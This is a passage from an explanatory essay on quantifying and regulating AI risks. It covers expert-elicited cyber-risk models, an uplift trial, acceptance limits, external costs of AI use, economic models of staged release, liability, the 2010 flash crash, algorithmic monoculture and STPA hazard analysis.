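Sampling also avoids the underestimate that can come from multiplying everyone's best guesses. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest values. Suppose the damage per attack is most likely $200,000 but could be as low as $50,000 or as high as $2 million. The average is $475,000, so the $10 million in the example becomes nearly $24 million.

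### Nine experts and five imitations

The estimates in the fifth step came from a Delphi exercise, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. SaferAI's team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. After the first round, people with strong forecasting records led a discussion of the disagreements.

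The exercise covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert and took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

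Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results show how well the imitation worked. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the experts' estimated increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The increases for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, although nobody knows whether the human or the model estimates were closer to the truth.

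The human estimates also had problems. Experts should be less certain when they disagree with everyone else, so the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

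### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for email fraud by amateurs. Expected harm rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could do every task in the benchmarks they used. None of the four factors was the main driver across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

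The researchers had already left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so "seven of nine" doesn't mean that AI helps with about 80% of attack types.

The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated harm fell. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down. The rest of the fall came from its ranges, which tended to be narrow and symmetrical, while the human-reviewed baselines often had a long tail of very costly attacks. In the example above, replacing a range of $50,000 to $2 million with one centred tightly on $200,000 cuts the average by 58%, even though the best guess stays the same.

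Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers but think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. Comparisons also need caution, because the narrow ranges helped to reverse the direction of the result in two scenarios. The human estimates for ransomware on small businesses are more reliable, but they are the opinions of nine people about one kind of attack.

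The models also leave out several things that matter for a release decision:

- Defenders don't respond, although many of them will use AI too. The researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster.
- Attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because the researchers judged that determined people can currently get round most safeguards. A developer with strong safeguards would have to add a factor for them.
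- The number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although an attack that works more often would probably attract more people.
- Experts estimate averages, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the total when damage is fat-tailed. They recommend modelling the extremes separately.

The risk models also compare a baseline where no attacker uses AI with a world where every attacker does. If attackers already have a model nearly as good as the new one, releasing the new one adds only part of the $18.8 million difference in the invented example. To work out what a release adds, a developer would need an estimate of harm with the existing models and another with the new one added.

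### Measuring one factor directly

The researchers would rather measure uplift than ask experts to estimate it. In a randomised trial, one group attempts a task with AI and another without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Trials are expensive, and some are impossible. For example, researchers cannot recruit a state's spies to attack real targets. Trials can also measure uplift only from models that already exist.

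Such a trial exists in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and asked them to attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only ordinary internet sources. The main outcome was completing the core tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

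With so few successes, the comparison is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. The trial does count against a large effect. One calculation cited in SaferAI's companion paper assumes that AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous virus by 10 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

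The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains on each step could matter, as the five-stage attack shows, but this range also includes no gain.

The trial measured one term in SaferAI's formula, the chance of success, for one kind of person. It did not measure how many people would try, whether trained biologists would gain more or how much damage a success would do. The AI was also from mid-2025, and later models may help more. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have come out. A developer assessing a new model could start from the trial's result but would need a new measurement, or an expert's guess, of the difference between the two generations.

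### Acceptance limits

Once analysts have estimated the harm, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. To help with this, many industries use a frequency-consequence curve, which plots how often events of at least a given size happen. It is the curve of possible losses that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. For the example agent's faulty updates, losses of $8 million or more happen about once in 1,000 days and losses of $200 million about once in 5,000.

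Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. In the Netherlands, the guideline for a chemical plant is that accidents killing 10 or more people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and accidents killing 100 or more no more than once in 10 million years. The guideline therefore requires accidents to be a hundred times rarer when the number of deaths is ten times higher. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (2001), sets a limit at a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening is above one in 5,000 a year.

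A fat tail can cross such a line far beyond the range of the data. Suppose a risk is 100 times below the Dutch limit for 10 deaths and has a tail exponent of 1.1. Events ten times as large are then only about 13 times as rare, and the risk would exceed the limit above about 1,700 deaths. An analyst who checked only small accidents would conclude that the risk was acceptable.

Murray and colleagues propose using their models to apply such limits to AI. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add no more than $100 million a year to the damage from a class of cyberattacks, and the attack in the invented example represents a tenth of that class. Its share of the limit is then $10 million. AI adds $18.8 million to the damage from this attack, so safeguards would have to prevent at least 47% of the extra harm, and the developer would test whether they do. The method is weakest in its estimate that the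 attack represents a tenth of the class, because that is a guess about attacks nobody has modelled.

Supporters of such limits point out that they give safeguards a target, like the 47% here, which capability thresholds don't. Numerical estimates can also be checked against actual losses. Murray and colleagues say that analysts should review a model if it predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't change. A company's claim that a risk is "significant" can't be checked in this way. Critics can reply that the estimates aren't yet good enough for limits to be enforced. When two sets of estimates for the same attack differ by a factor of ten, a company can meet the limit under one set and miss it under the other.

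Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should set limits on risk and use them to choose their capability thresholds. They thought companies should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. They considered regulators the most legitimate body to set the risk limits.

### Khlaaf's objection

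In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that AI researchers were borrowing methods designed for hardware, such as fault trees, without the assumptions that make them work. Hardware parts wear out at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software failures are systematic, so measuring random failures doesn't find their cause. A design flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, until somebody changes the design.

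Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is too low for anyone to confirm by flying, since it equals about 114,000 years of continuous flight by Murray and colleagues' conversion. Software engineers deal with this problem by following stricter design and testing rules where a failure would be more dangerous. Khlaaf argued that AI developers can't rely on design rules, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She also thought it was hard to set a tolerable level of risk for failures that nobody could yet quantify.

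One reply is that a systematic failure can still have a frequency, because customers trigger it at random. If a flaw appears whenever a customer uses a particular payment app, and one conversation in a million involves that app, the example agent will fail about ten times a day. Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability as a state of knowledge goes further, letting analysts assign a probability to a flaw that either exists or doesn't.

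The newer methods also avoid some of what she criticised. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that failure rates for parts are not enough, and instead trace paths from an AI's abilities to harms. In SaferAI's models, the AI does what the attacker wants rather than breaking like a component, and the uncertain quantities are mostly about people.

Her objection still applies when analysts multiply AI failure rates. Suppose a second copy of the example agent checks each payment, and each copy misses 1% of the bad ones. If they failed independently, one bad payment in 10,000 would get past both. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same payments, so the true rate could be as high as one in 100.

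Khlaaf's own proposal was to assess an AI system for each intended use, within defined operating conditions. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a snowy city. Aviation regulators similarly approve particular aircraft designs, not aircraft in general. A developer could assess the example agent for refunds of up to $50 from clothing shops, then separately for anything else. This shortens the list of scenarios and makes the estimates easier to check. Her method still uses some numbers, since it ranks each hazard by its probability and severity.

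Limiting an agent to defined conditions of use works best against accidents, because a developer can block it from spending more than $50 or buying from anywhere other than clothing shops. Criminals ignore the intended use, and a developer can't enforce it on a model that anyone can download. For those cases, it seems unavoidable to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed, even if the estimate comes from only nine experts.

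## How are costs to people outside the transaction foreseen and counted?

SaferAI's models estimate the losses that criminals cause their victims. Ordinary, lawful use of an AI system can also impose costs on outsiders, and these don't appear in police reports. To count these costs, an analyst first has to separate them from losses that only look similar.

### Which losses count

Suppose a customer always bought her boots from one shop for $80, and the example agent finds the same pair elsewhere for $70. The old shop loses a sale, the new shop gains one, and the customer saves $10. If both shops pay the same for their stock, the gains and losses cancel. Economists call the old shop's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on outsiders that works only through prices, and they usually leave it out of the total. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*,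 treat the price of AI the same way. A higher price moves money from users to the developer without changing society's total.

The old shop's owner may still be ruined, and a government may want to help him. Gains elsewhere also no longer offset the losses if his staff can't find other work. But an analyst who counted every competitor's lost sales as harm would oppose any shop that won customers by charging less.

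When a customer's AI system sends a shop owner forty messages and wears the owner down into giving a refund, the refund is a transfer, since the customer gains what the owner loses. The afternoon the owner spent on the messages is an externality, because nobody gains that time and neither the customer nor the developer compensates the owner for it.

People can also harm themselves without noticing, which economists call an internality. A customer might let the agent write all her letters and gradually lose the skill. In Guerreiro and his co-authors' model, a user who gets $10 of value from a product and expects it to do her $4 of harm will pay at most $6, so the harm reduces the developer's income. If she doesn't foresee the harm, she pays the full $10. The developer then has no financial reason to prevent it, and is more likely to release a product that does more harm than good.

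### Two minutes saved, three minutes lost

Suppose each of the example agent's 10 million daily conversations produces one message that somebody has to read. The agent saves the sender two minutes, but its message is longer and vaguer than one the sender would have typed, so the reader spends three extra minutes on it. Senders save about 333,000 hours a day and readers lose 500,000. If an hour is worth $20, society loses about $3.3 million a day, while a survey of the agent's users would show a gain of about $6.7 million.

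If everyone sends and receives one such message a day, everyone loses a minute a day. No sender has a reason to stop, because someone who goes back to typing loses another two minutes and still receives the same messages.

The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the cost they impose on others. If a message written by the agent takes its reader three extra minutes, the tax at $20 an hour is $1. A sender who saves two minutes by using the agent gains only 67 cents, so he would type the message himself. A sender who saves ten minutes gains $3.33 and would pay the tax, which is the right result because he saves more time than the reader loses. To set the tax, someone has to measure the reader's extra time. The developer could do this before release by timing people as they read the agent's messages and messages that customers typed themselves, but the readers are not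 its customers, so it has little reason to run the test.

### The burden on software maintainers

Something similar has happened in open-source software, where maintainers, often volunteers, check the changes that outsiders propose. AI tools make a change much quicker to write, but a person still has to review it.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026) reports that low-quality AI-generated code was exhausting the maintainers of Godot, a tool for making video games. It is a February 2026 entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated. One software team quoted in The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop* received 30 proposed changes a day and had six reviewers. If each review took half an hour, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day reviewing.

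Some projects responded by restricting outside contributions. Nesbitt's *OSS Is Going Just Great* lists curl, a widely used data transfer tool, which stopped paying outsiders for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, and tldraw, a drawing program, which began automatically closing all outside proposals. Geerling, who manages over 300 projects, reports in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that the code-hosting site GitHub added an option to turn off proposals entirely. These measures protect maintainers, but blocking proposals also shuts out careful contributors.

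Nesbitt also lists slopsquatting, in which someone registers a package name that an AI model has made up and waits for users to install it. Under this heading, he reports that people or their software downloaded 128 "phantom" packages 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026. The figure measures exposure rather than damage. Any harm would fall partly on the careless programmer and partly on that programmer's customers, who had no part in the choice to install the package.

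Most of this evidence comes from people who feel harmed, and none of it compares their lost hours with the value of good contributions written with AI. No developer of coding tools seems to have published a pre-release estimate of either cost. Developers could have roughly estimated the reviewing burden, since anyone could have foreseen that AI would speed up writing code but not reviewing it. It was much harder to predict how many people would send code they hadn't checked.

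### A limited release as an experiment

When a cost is hard to predict, a developer can release the product to a few people and see what happens. In their May 2026 preprint, Guerreiro and his co-authors work out when a regulator should require this. Their model has two periods, one developer and a population of N people.

- External harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If μ people use the product, everyone in the population loses φ²μ, where φ² is a severity that nobody knows in advance.
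- A release to μ people yields information about the harm with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes it certain. Because α is below 1, the first users teach more than later ones.
- The developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the rest of society.

We can apply this to the example agent with invented figures. The population is 100 million, and the agent is worth $10 a year to each user. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent does no harm to others and a 20% chance that each user causes others $100 of harm a year. Let κ be the whole population and α be ½, so that the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of the population using the agent.

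Each user brings a benefit of $10 and an expected harm of $20, so releasing the agent to everyone loses an expected $10 per person. A ban has no gain or loss. Releasing the agent to a share s of the population costs an average of 10s dollars per person in the first year. With probability √s, the release reveals the truth about the harm. There is an 80% chance that the news is good, in which case everyone can gain $10 in the second year. The expected gain over the two years is therefore 8√s − 10s dollars per person, which is highest at s = 0.16. The best plan is to release the agent to 16 million people, which has a 40% chance of revealing the truth and an expected total gain of $160 million.

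### Why taxes fall short in the model

Suppose the developer thinks the chance of harm is 2%, not 20%, and bears none of the harm itself. The results, judged by the regulator's odds, depend on the rule:

| Rule | People who get the agent in year one | Expected result over two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | −$2 billion |
| Tax on realised harm | 100 million | −$200 million |
| Ban | 0 | $0 |
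| Tax on expected harm | 24 million | +$152 million |
| Limit of 16 million, then a decision | 16 million | +$160 million |

A tax on realised harm makes the developer pay $100 per user if the harm occurs. The developer expects to pay only $2 per user and earns $10, so it releases the agent to everyone at once. By the second year, the developer knows whether the agent is harmful and withdraws it if it is, so the tax prevents further harm but not the harm done in the first year.

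A tax on expected harm, based on the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm, charges $20 per user in advance. The developer then loses $10 on each early user, which it accepts as the price of a test. But it is almost sure the test will show that the agent is safe, so it values the test too highly and runs it on 24 million people. The error costs only $8 million here. If the regulator put the chance of harm at 50%, the best test would cover about 390,000 people, but the developer would choose 1.5 million, and that choice would reduce the expected gain from about $16 million to about $1 million.

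The regulator could correct this with a surcharge that depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. But the regulator can't observe that estimate, and if it asks, the developer can pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is. A single tax set for the average developer leads some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

The two-stage rule avoids this problem because the regulator needs only its own estimates. It first decides whether the product is safe enough for full release. If not, it limits the number of users, and every developer optimistic enough to want more users sells up to the limit. After this trial, the regulator allows the product or withdraws it. Financial regulators already use such limited trials, called sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators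 that have followed.

The rule reaches the optimum partly by definition, because the model measures welfare using society's beliefs. If the developer's 2% were the right figure, releasing to everyone would have an expected gain of about $1.8 billion, and the limit would reduce it to about $520 million. The result also concerns taxes that rise in a straight line with sales. Guerreiro and his co-authors acknowledge that a tax could work if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the number of users differed from the optimum, but such a tax would in effect be a limit on users.

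### When taxes are enough

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses a different model and favours taxes and liability over bans. In the model, either of two rival versions of a technology may turn out to be harmful. Gans proves that, under a particular assumption about how research effort turns into progress, a tax equal to the expected harm leads both users and researchers to make the best choices.

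He then weakens the regulator's tools by assuming that it can act only on proven harm and that no company can pay more than the technology has earned. Under these limits, a ban on research does worse than a ban on use. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability for actual harm does at least as well as a tax, because liability makes people cautious even about a version not yet proved harmful. Bans look better if the harm is too large for any foreseeable improvement to outweigh.

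The two models differ mainly in whether people agree about the risk. In Gans's model, everyone starts with the same estimate of it. Guerreiro and his co-authors also find that a tax on realised harm works when the developer and society agree. In the example, a developer who accepted the 20% would expect to pay $20 for every $10 it earned, and would choose to test on 16 million people even if no limit were set.

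The choice between a tax and a limit therefore depends largely on whether developers underestimate the harm their products do. As evidence of disagreement, Guerreiro and his co-authors mention that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, while his fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismissed such fears. But disagreement among experts doesn't show that the model is right to assume that the people who release AI systems are more hopeful than everyone else.

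### Releasing sooner or later

Economists also disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to wait. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of the population using it. Suppose the chance that the example agent is harmful is 15%. Releasing it to everyone has an expected loss of $5 per person in the first year, but reveals whether it is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw it, the second year brings an 85% chance of a $10 gain per person. The expected total over both years is a gain of $3.50 per person, so the regulator should release the agent to everyone at once, despite the expected first-year loss. If the chance of harm is 20%, the expected total is a loss of $2 per person, and the regulator should not release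 the agent at all.

Gans never recommends a partial release in this case because each extra user adds the same amount to the chance of learning. The argument for testing on a few people first depends on early users revealing more than later ones. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how much early users reveal.

If a release can't be undone, Gans's advice depends on what the regulator expects. A regulator who thinks AI is probably worthwhile should allow less of it at first than if nothing could be learned, but one who thinks it is probably harmful may still allow a little to find out whether it is. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Guerreiro and his co-authors treat the irreversible case more simply. The regulator compares expected benefit with expected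 harm once, and in the example it would ban an agent that is probably harmless.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a strong case for delay. In its model, a new technology may carry a hidden disaster, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to stop using it. Society learns about the risk as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the paper's illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy lets the safest industries adopt first and the others follow as the chance of disaster falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

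If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that faster progress justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up little by comparison when future benefits are growing quickly. This holds only in industries where the damage exceeds what the technology produces, but where the damage is smaller, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

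They also find that private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage, and that industries sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax for all industries can slow adoption but can't change its order. They suggest a separate tax for each industry, or a rule that lets low-risk industries adopt freely and makes the others wait.

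All of this depends on researchers learning more over time. Gans calls this "lab learning", and it suits harms that they can find without a public release. Replaying old conversations with a new model is an example, and no shop owner reads the messages. Gans points out that laboratory work can reveal direct effects but may miss those that appear once people change their behaviour.

### Does a limited release reveal the harm?

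A limited release puts the agent's messages in front of real shop owners, but its value depends heavily on how much the developer learns from it. In the example, the test was worth $160 million when certainty required the whole population. If one million users were enough for certainty, the test would cost $10 million, and the expected gain would be $790 million.

The test can also pass a harmful agent. Suppose it passes half of them. After a clean result, the chance that the agent is harmful falls from 20% to 11%, so the expected harm is still $11 per user, against a benefit of $10. The regulator should refuse the release even if the agent passes, which makes the test useless. In this example, a test is worth running only if it misses fewer than about 44% of harmful agents.

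External harms are especially easy to miss, because a survey of the 16 million users wouldn't reach the people who read their messages.

Harm also probably doesn't grow in proportion to use. One careless proposal a week is a nuisance to a software maintainer, but 30 a day may lead the project to refuse all outside help. A small trial might never reach the volume at which serious damage starts. It might also miss harms that arise when many agents react to one another.

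Some harms also appear slowly. In the model by Guerreiro and his co-authors, first-period harm can differ from long-run harm only by a random amount that averages zero, so a trial is right on average about the long run. But if an AI system weakens people's skills over ten years, every one-year trial will underestimate the damage.

Finally, the regulator has to be able to withdraw the product. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), an article on an earlier version of the model, describes withdrawing the technology behind ChatGPT as "all but impossible" because it is already part of so many open-source applications.

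### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Guerreiro and his co-authors describe it as a way to learn about Mythos's risks before wider use, and as exactly the kind of testing their economic model predicts. They add that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

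In the model, a developer tests voluntarily only when it expects its own share of the external harm to exceed what it would earn from immediate sales, so a company that bore none of the harm would never do so. By this logic, Anthropic expected to bear some of the damage itself, perhaps through lawsuits or harm to its reputation. It may also have been more worried than the optimistic developers in the model. But a company can also limit access for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, so one restricted release is weak evidence about its beliefs.

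The release also lacked the second half of the two-stage rule. Anthropic, rather than a regulator, chose the number of users and would decide on wider release. The model assumes that everyone sees the result of the test, but in practice a company can choose how much to publish.

A restricted release also can't measure the harm done by people it keeps out. If the early users are organisations the developer trusts, their use can reveal what the model can do and what accidents it causes, but not how many criminals would use it, which is one of the four numbers in SaferAI's formula.

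### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to look for that damage before release. Like the tax on realised harm, liability fails if the company is too optimistic about the risk. It also fails if the company can't pay. If the example agent were released to everyone and turned out to be harmful, it would cause $10 billion of damage in a year when the developer earned $1 billion. A developer that can lose only its revenue would treat a 20% chance of disaster as an expected cost of $2 per user, so it would release the agent to everyone even if it agreed with the regulator about the odds.

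Guerreiro and his co-authors became less favourable to liability as their work developed. According to Kellogg Insight, their early 2024 version recommended mandatory testing with limited liability, and would have let regulators exempt products that differed little from existing ones. The 2026 version, in which developers do not reveal their beliefs, instead pairs testing with a regulator's approval. They still think liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risk.

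Compulsory insurance could fix some of these weaknesses. An insurer that put the chance of harm at 20% would charge the developer about $20 per user, whatever the developer believed. The premium would work like a tax on expected harm, as estimated by the insurer. The insurer has reason to estimate carefully because its own money is at stake.

Some insurers exclude AI liability, which Guerreiro and his co-authors interpret as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. An exclusion suggests that the insurer found no price at which it would sell the cover, so the risk stays with the insured company or the people it harms. The exclusion doesn't show how large the damage would be, because insurers may refuse cover when they expect large losses, when they have no record of past claims, or when one faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

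Insurance also covers only harm that somebody could claim for. Nobody would sue over the three minutes that a reader loses to a bad message, even when these losses total 500,000 hours a day across all readers, so an insurer has no need to exclude them.

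## How can analysts find harms that arise from the whole system?

A limited release may be too small to reveal what happens when millions of copies of an agent react to one another and to everyone else. Testing each part more thoroughly doesn't solve this, because a system can do harm even when every part works as designed. One example is the "flash crash" in American financial markets on 6 May 2010.

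### The flash crash

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

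High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for the most intense 14 seconds, when these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The company's program tied its selling rate to trading volume, so this trading also made it aim to sell faster. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times the level earlier in the day.

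The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. But the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

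The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that its automatic controls "operated as designed" and that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. It had an interest in defending its controls, but others also declined to blame one party. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders worsened the crash without causing it. These accounts aren't fully independent, since Kirilenko and his three co-authors had all worked for Chilton's agency as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on their early analysis.

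If the mutual fund company had tested its program on recorded prices from an ordinary day, the program would have passed, because recorded traders can't react to a new seller. Testing an unreleased AI model by replaying old conversations has the same limitation.

### A hundred firms and one model

A harm can also arise without the parts reacting to each other, because they are all the same. Suppose 100 firms each use an AI model to make an important decision every day, and each firm gets it wrong on 1% of days. The firms could use 100 unrelated models or share one.

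| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that fail each day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm fails on a given day | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 10 fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

An inspector who tested the firms one at a time would find a 1% error rate whether they shared a model or used separate ones. The shared model would even look safer at first, because there is a 74% chance of seeing no failures in a month of observation. But simultaneous failures do more harm when losses grow faster than the number of failures. If one bank wrongly freezes its customers' accounts, they can borrow from friends who bank elsewhere, but not if every bank does it on the same morning.

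Reducing the overlap in firms' errors makes joint failures less frequent only in proportion. If half of each firm's errors come from a shared model and half from its own staff, all 100 firms still fail together about once in 200 days. But a shared model may get more testing than any firm could give its own, and a low enough error rate could make up for the correlation.

Researchers call reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can make decisions worse overall, even without a sudden breakdown and even when the algorithm is more accurate for any one firm. Suppose two firms each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects a strong applicant 20% of the time. If the recruiters err independently, both reject her 4% of the time. If the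 firms switch to one algorithm that wrongly rejects her 10% of the time, each firm makes half as many mistakes, but both reject her 10% of the time.

This depends on the recruiters making different mistakes. If they share the same prejudices, the algorithm may be an improvement, so an analyst needs to know what it would replace as well as how accurate it is.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

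Before doing such a sum, someone must notice that the firms share a model. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic way to look for such connections, and engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. A fault tree often ends at parts that failed, whereas STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, meaning that nobody kept the system within safe limits, which can happen even when no part breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four steps, which we can apply to the example agent.

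**Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the losses, which are the outcomes that the people involved consider unacceptable. For the example agent, these include customers losing money and shop owners losing money or working time. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. Kaplan and Garrick used "hazard" for a source of danger, such as the ocean, but in STPA it means a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) places this hazardous state between a safe state and a loss.

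One hazard is that copies of the agent together order more than a seller can supply, which leads to a loss if the seller takes the money and goes bankrupt. Analysts can turn this hazard into a safety rule that the copies' combined orders must not exceed what a seller can supply. Testing one copy can't check this rule, because no single copy has access to the total.

**Who directs and informs whom.** The analysts next draw a diagram of everyone who gives instructions, everyone who receives them and the information that comes back. For the example agent, a simple version contains these links:

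| Who gives the instruction | Who receives it | Instruction | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Agent | Buy boots for under $80 | Confirmation of the order |
| Agent | Shop | Orders and refund requests | Prices, stock and replies |
| Agent | Bank | Payments | Acceptance or refusal |
| Developer's operations team | Agent | Updates, spending limits and pauses | Error rates and customer complaints |

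Shops have no way to inform the operations team, and the copies don't exchange information, so nobody counts the orders that reach each seller. The developer can find both missing links on paper.

**Unsafe actions.** For every instruction in the diagram, the analysts ask four questions. Could it cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough? For the operations team's power to pause orders to a seller, the answers might be:

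| Way the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody pauses orders | Orders keep arriving after the seller has run out |
| Somebody pauses orders | Customers can't get medicine from the only pharmacy that stocks it |
| The pause comes at the wrong time | The seller has already taken money for 50,000 pairs of boots it doesn't have |
| The pause has the wrong length | It ends too soon, and all the delayed orders go through at once |

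The same questions apply to the agent's refund requests. An analyst who asks what happens if the agent keeps sending them for too long will see that the shop owner could receive forty messages.

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. The operations team might pause orders too late because it watches the agent's error rate, which stays low when each order is correct. The shop might update its stock figures only once an hour. The team might need permission from a sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of orders. A software bug might apply the pause only to new conversations, so orders continue in those already under way.

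Each scenario suggests a safeguard, such as a telephone line for shops or authority for the team to act alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, recommends going further by designing systems so that the hazard can't arise. For example, the developer could make every copy reserve stock from a shared count before ordering. This would prevent overselling even if the team was watching something else, as long as the count was right.

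### What the method added

Mylius tested STPA on a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI system. He found technical, human, organisational and operational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. He thinks the method is especially useful for finding technical weaknesses that matter only because of human ones, and cases where people follow a procedure that no longer suits the circumstances. Analysts also record which loss each scenario leads to, so they can tell what to revise when the system changes.

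The comparison was an easy test for STPA, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius fully analysed only one type of loss, for a system described on paper, and no other team applied a different method for comparison. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and he recommends that AI companies try it on a real system and track its costs and benefits.

STPA also gives no probabilities. It lists the bug and the sales manager's bonus without ranking them, so the analyst has to decide which matters more. Probabilistic risk assessment can then estimate how likely the scenarios are, but only those that someone has already listed.

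### Structural risk

Some harms come from changes in incentives and institutions, with no single culprit. Koessler and Schuett separate these structural risks from accidents and misuse. For more on them, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) refers readers to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

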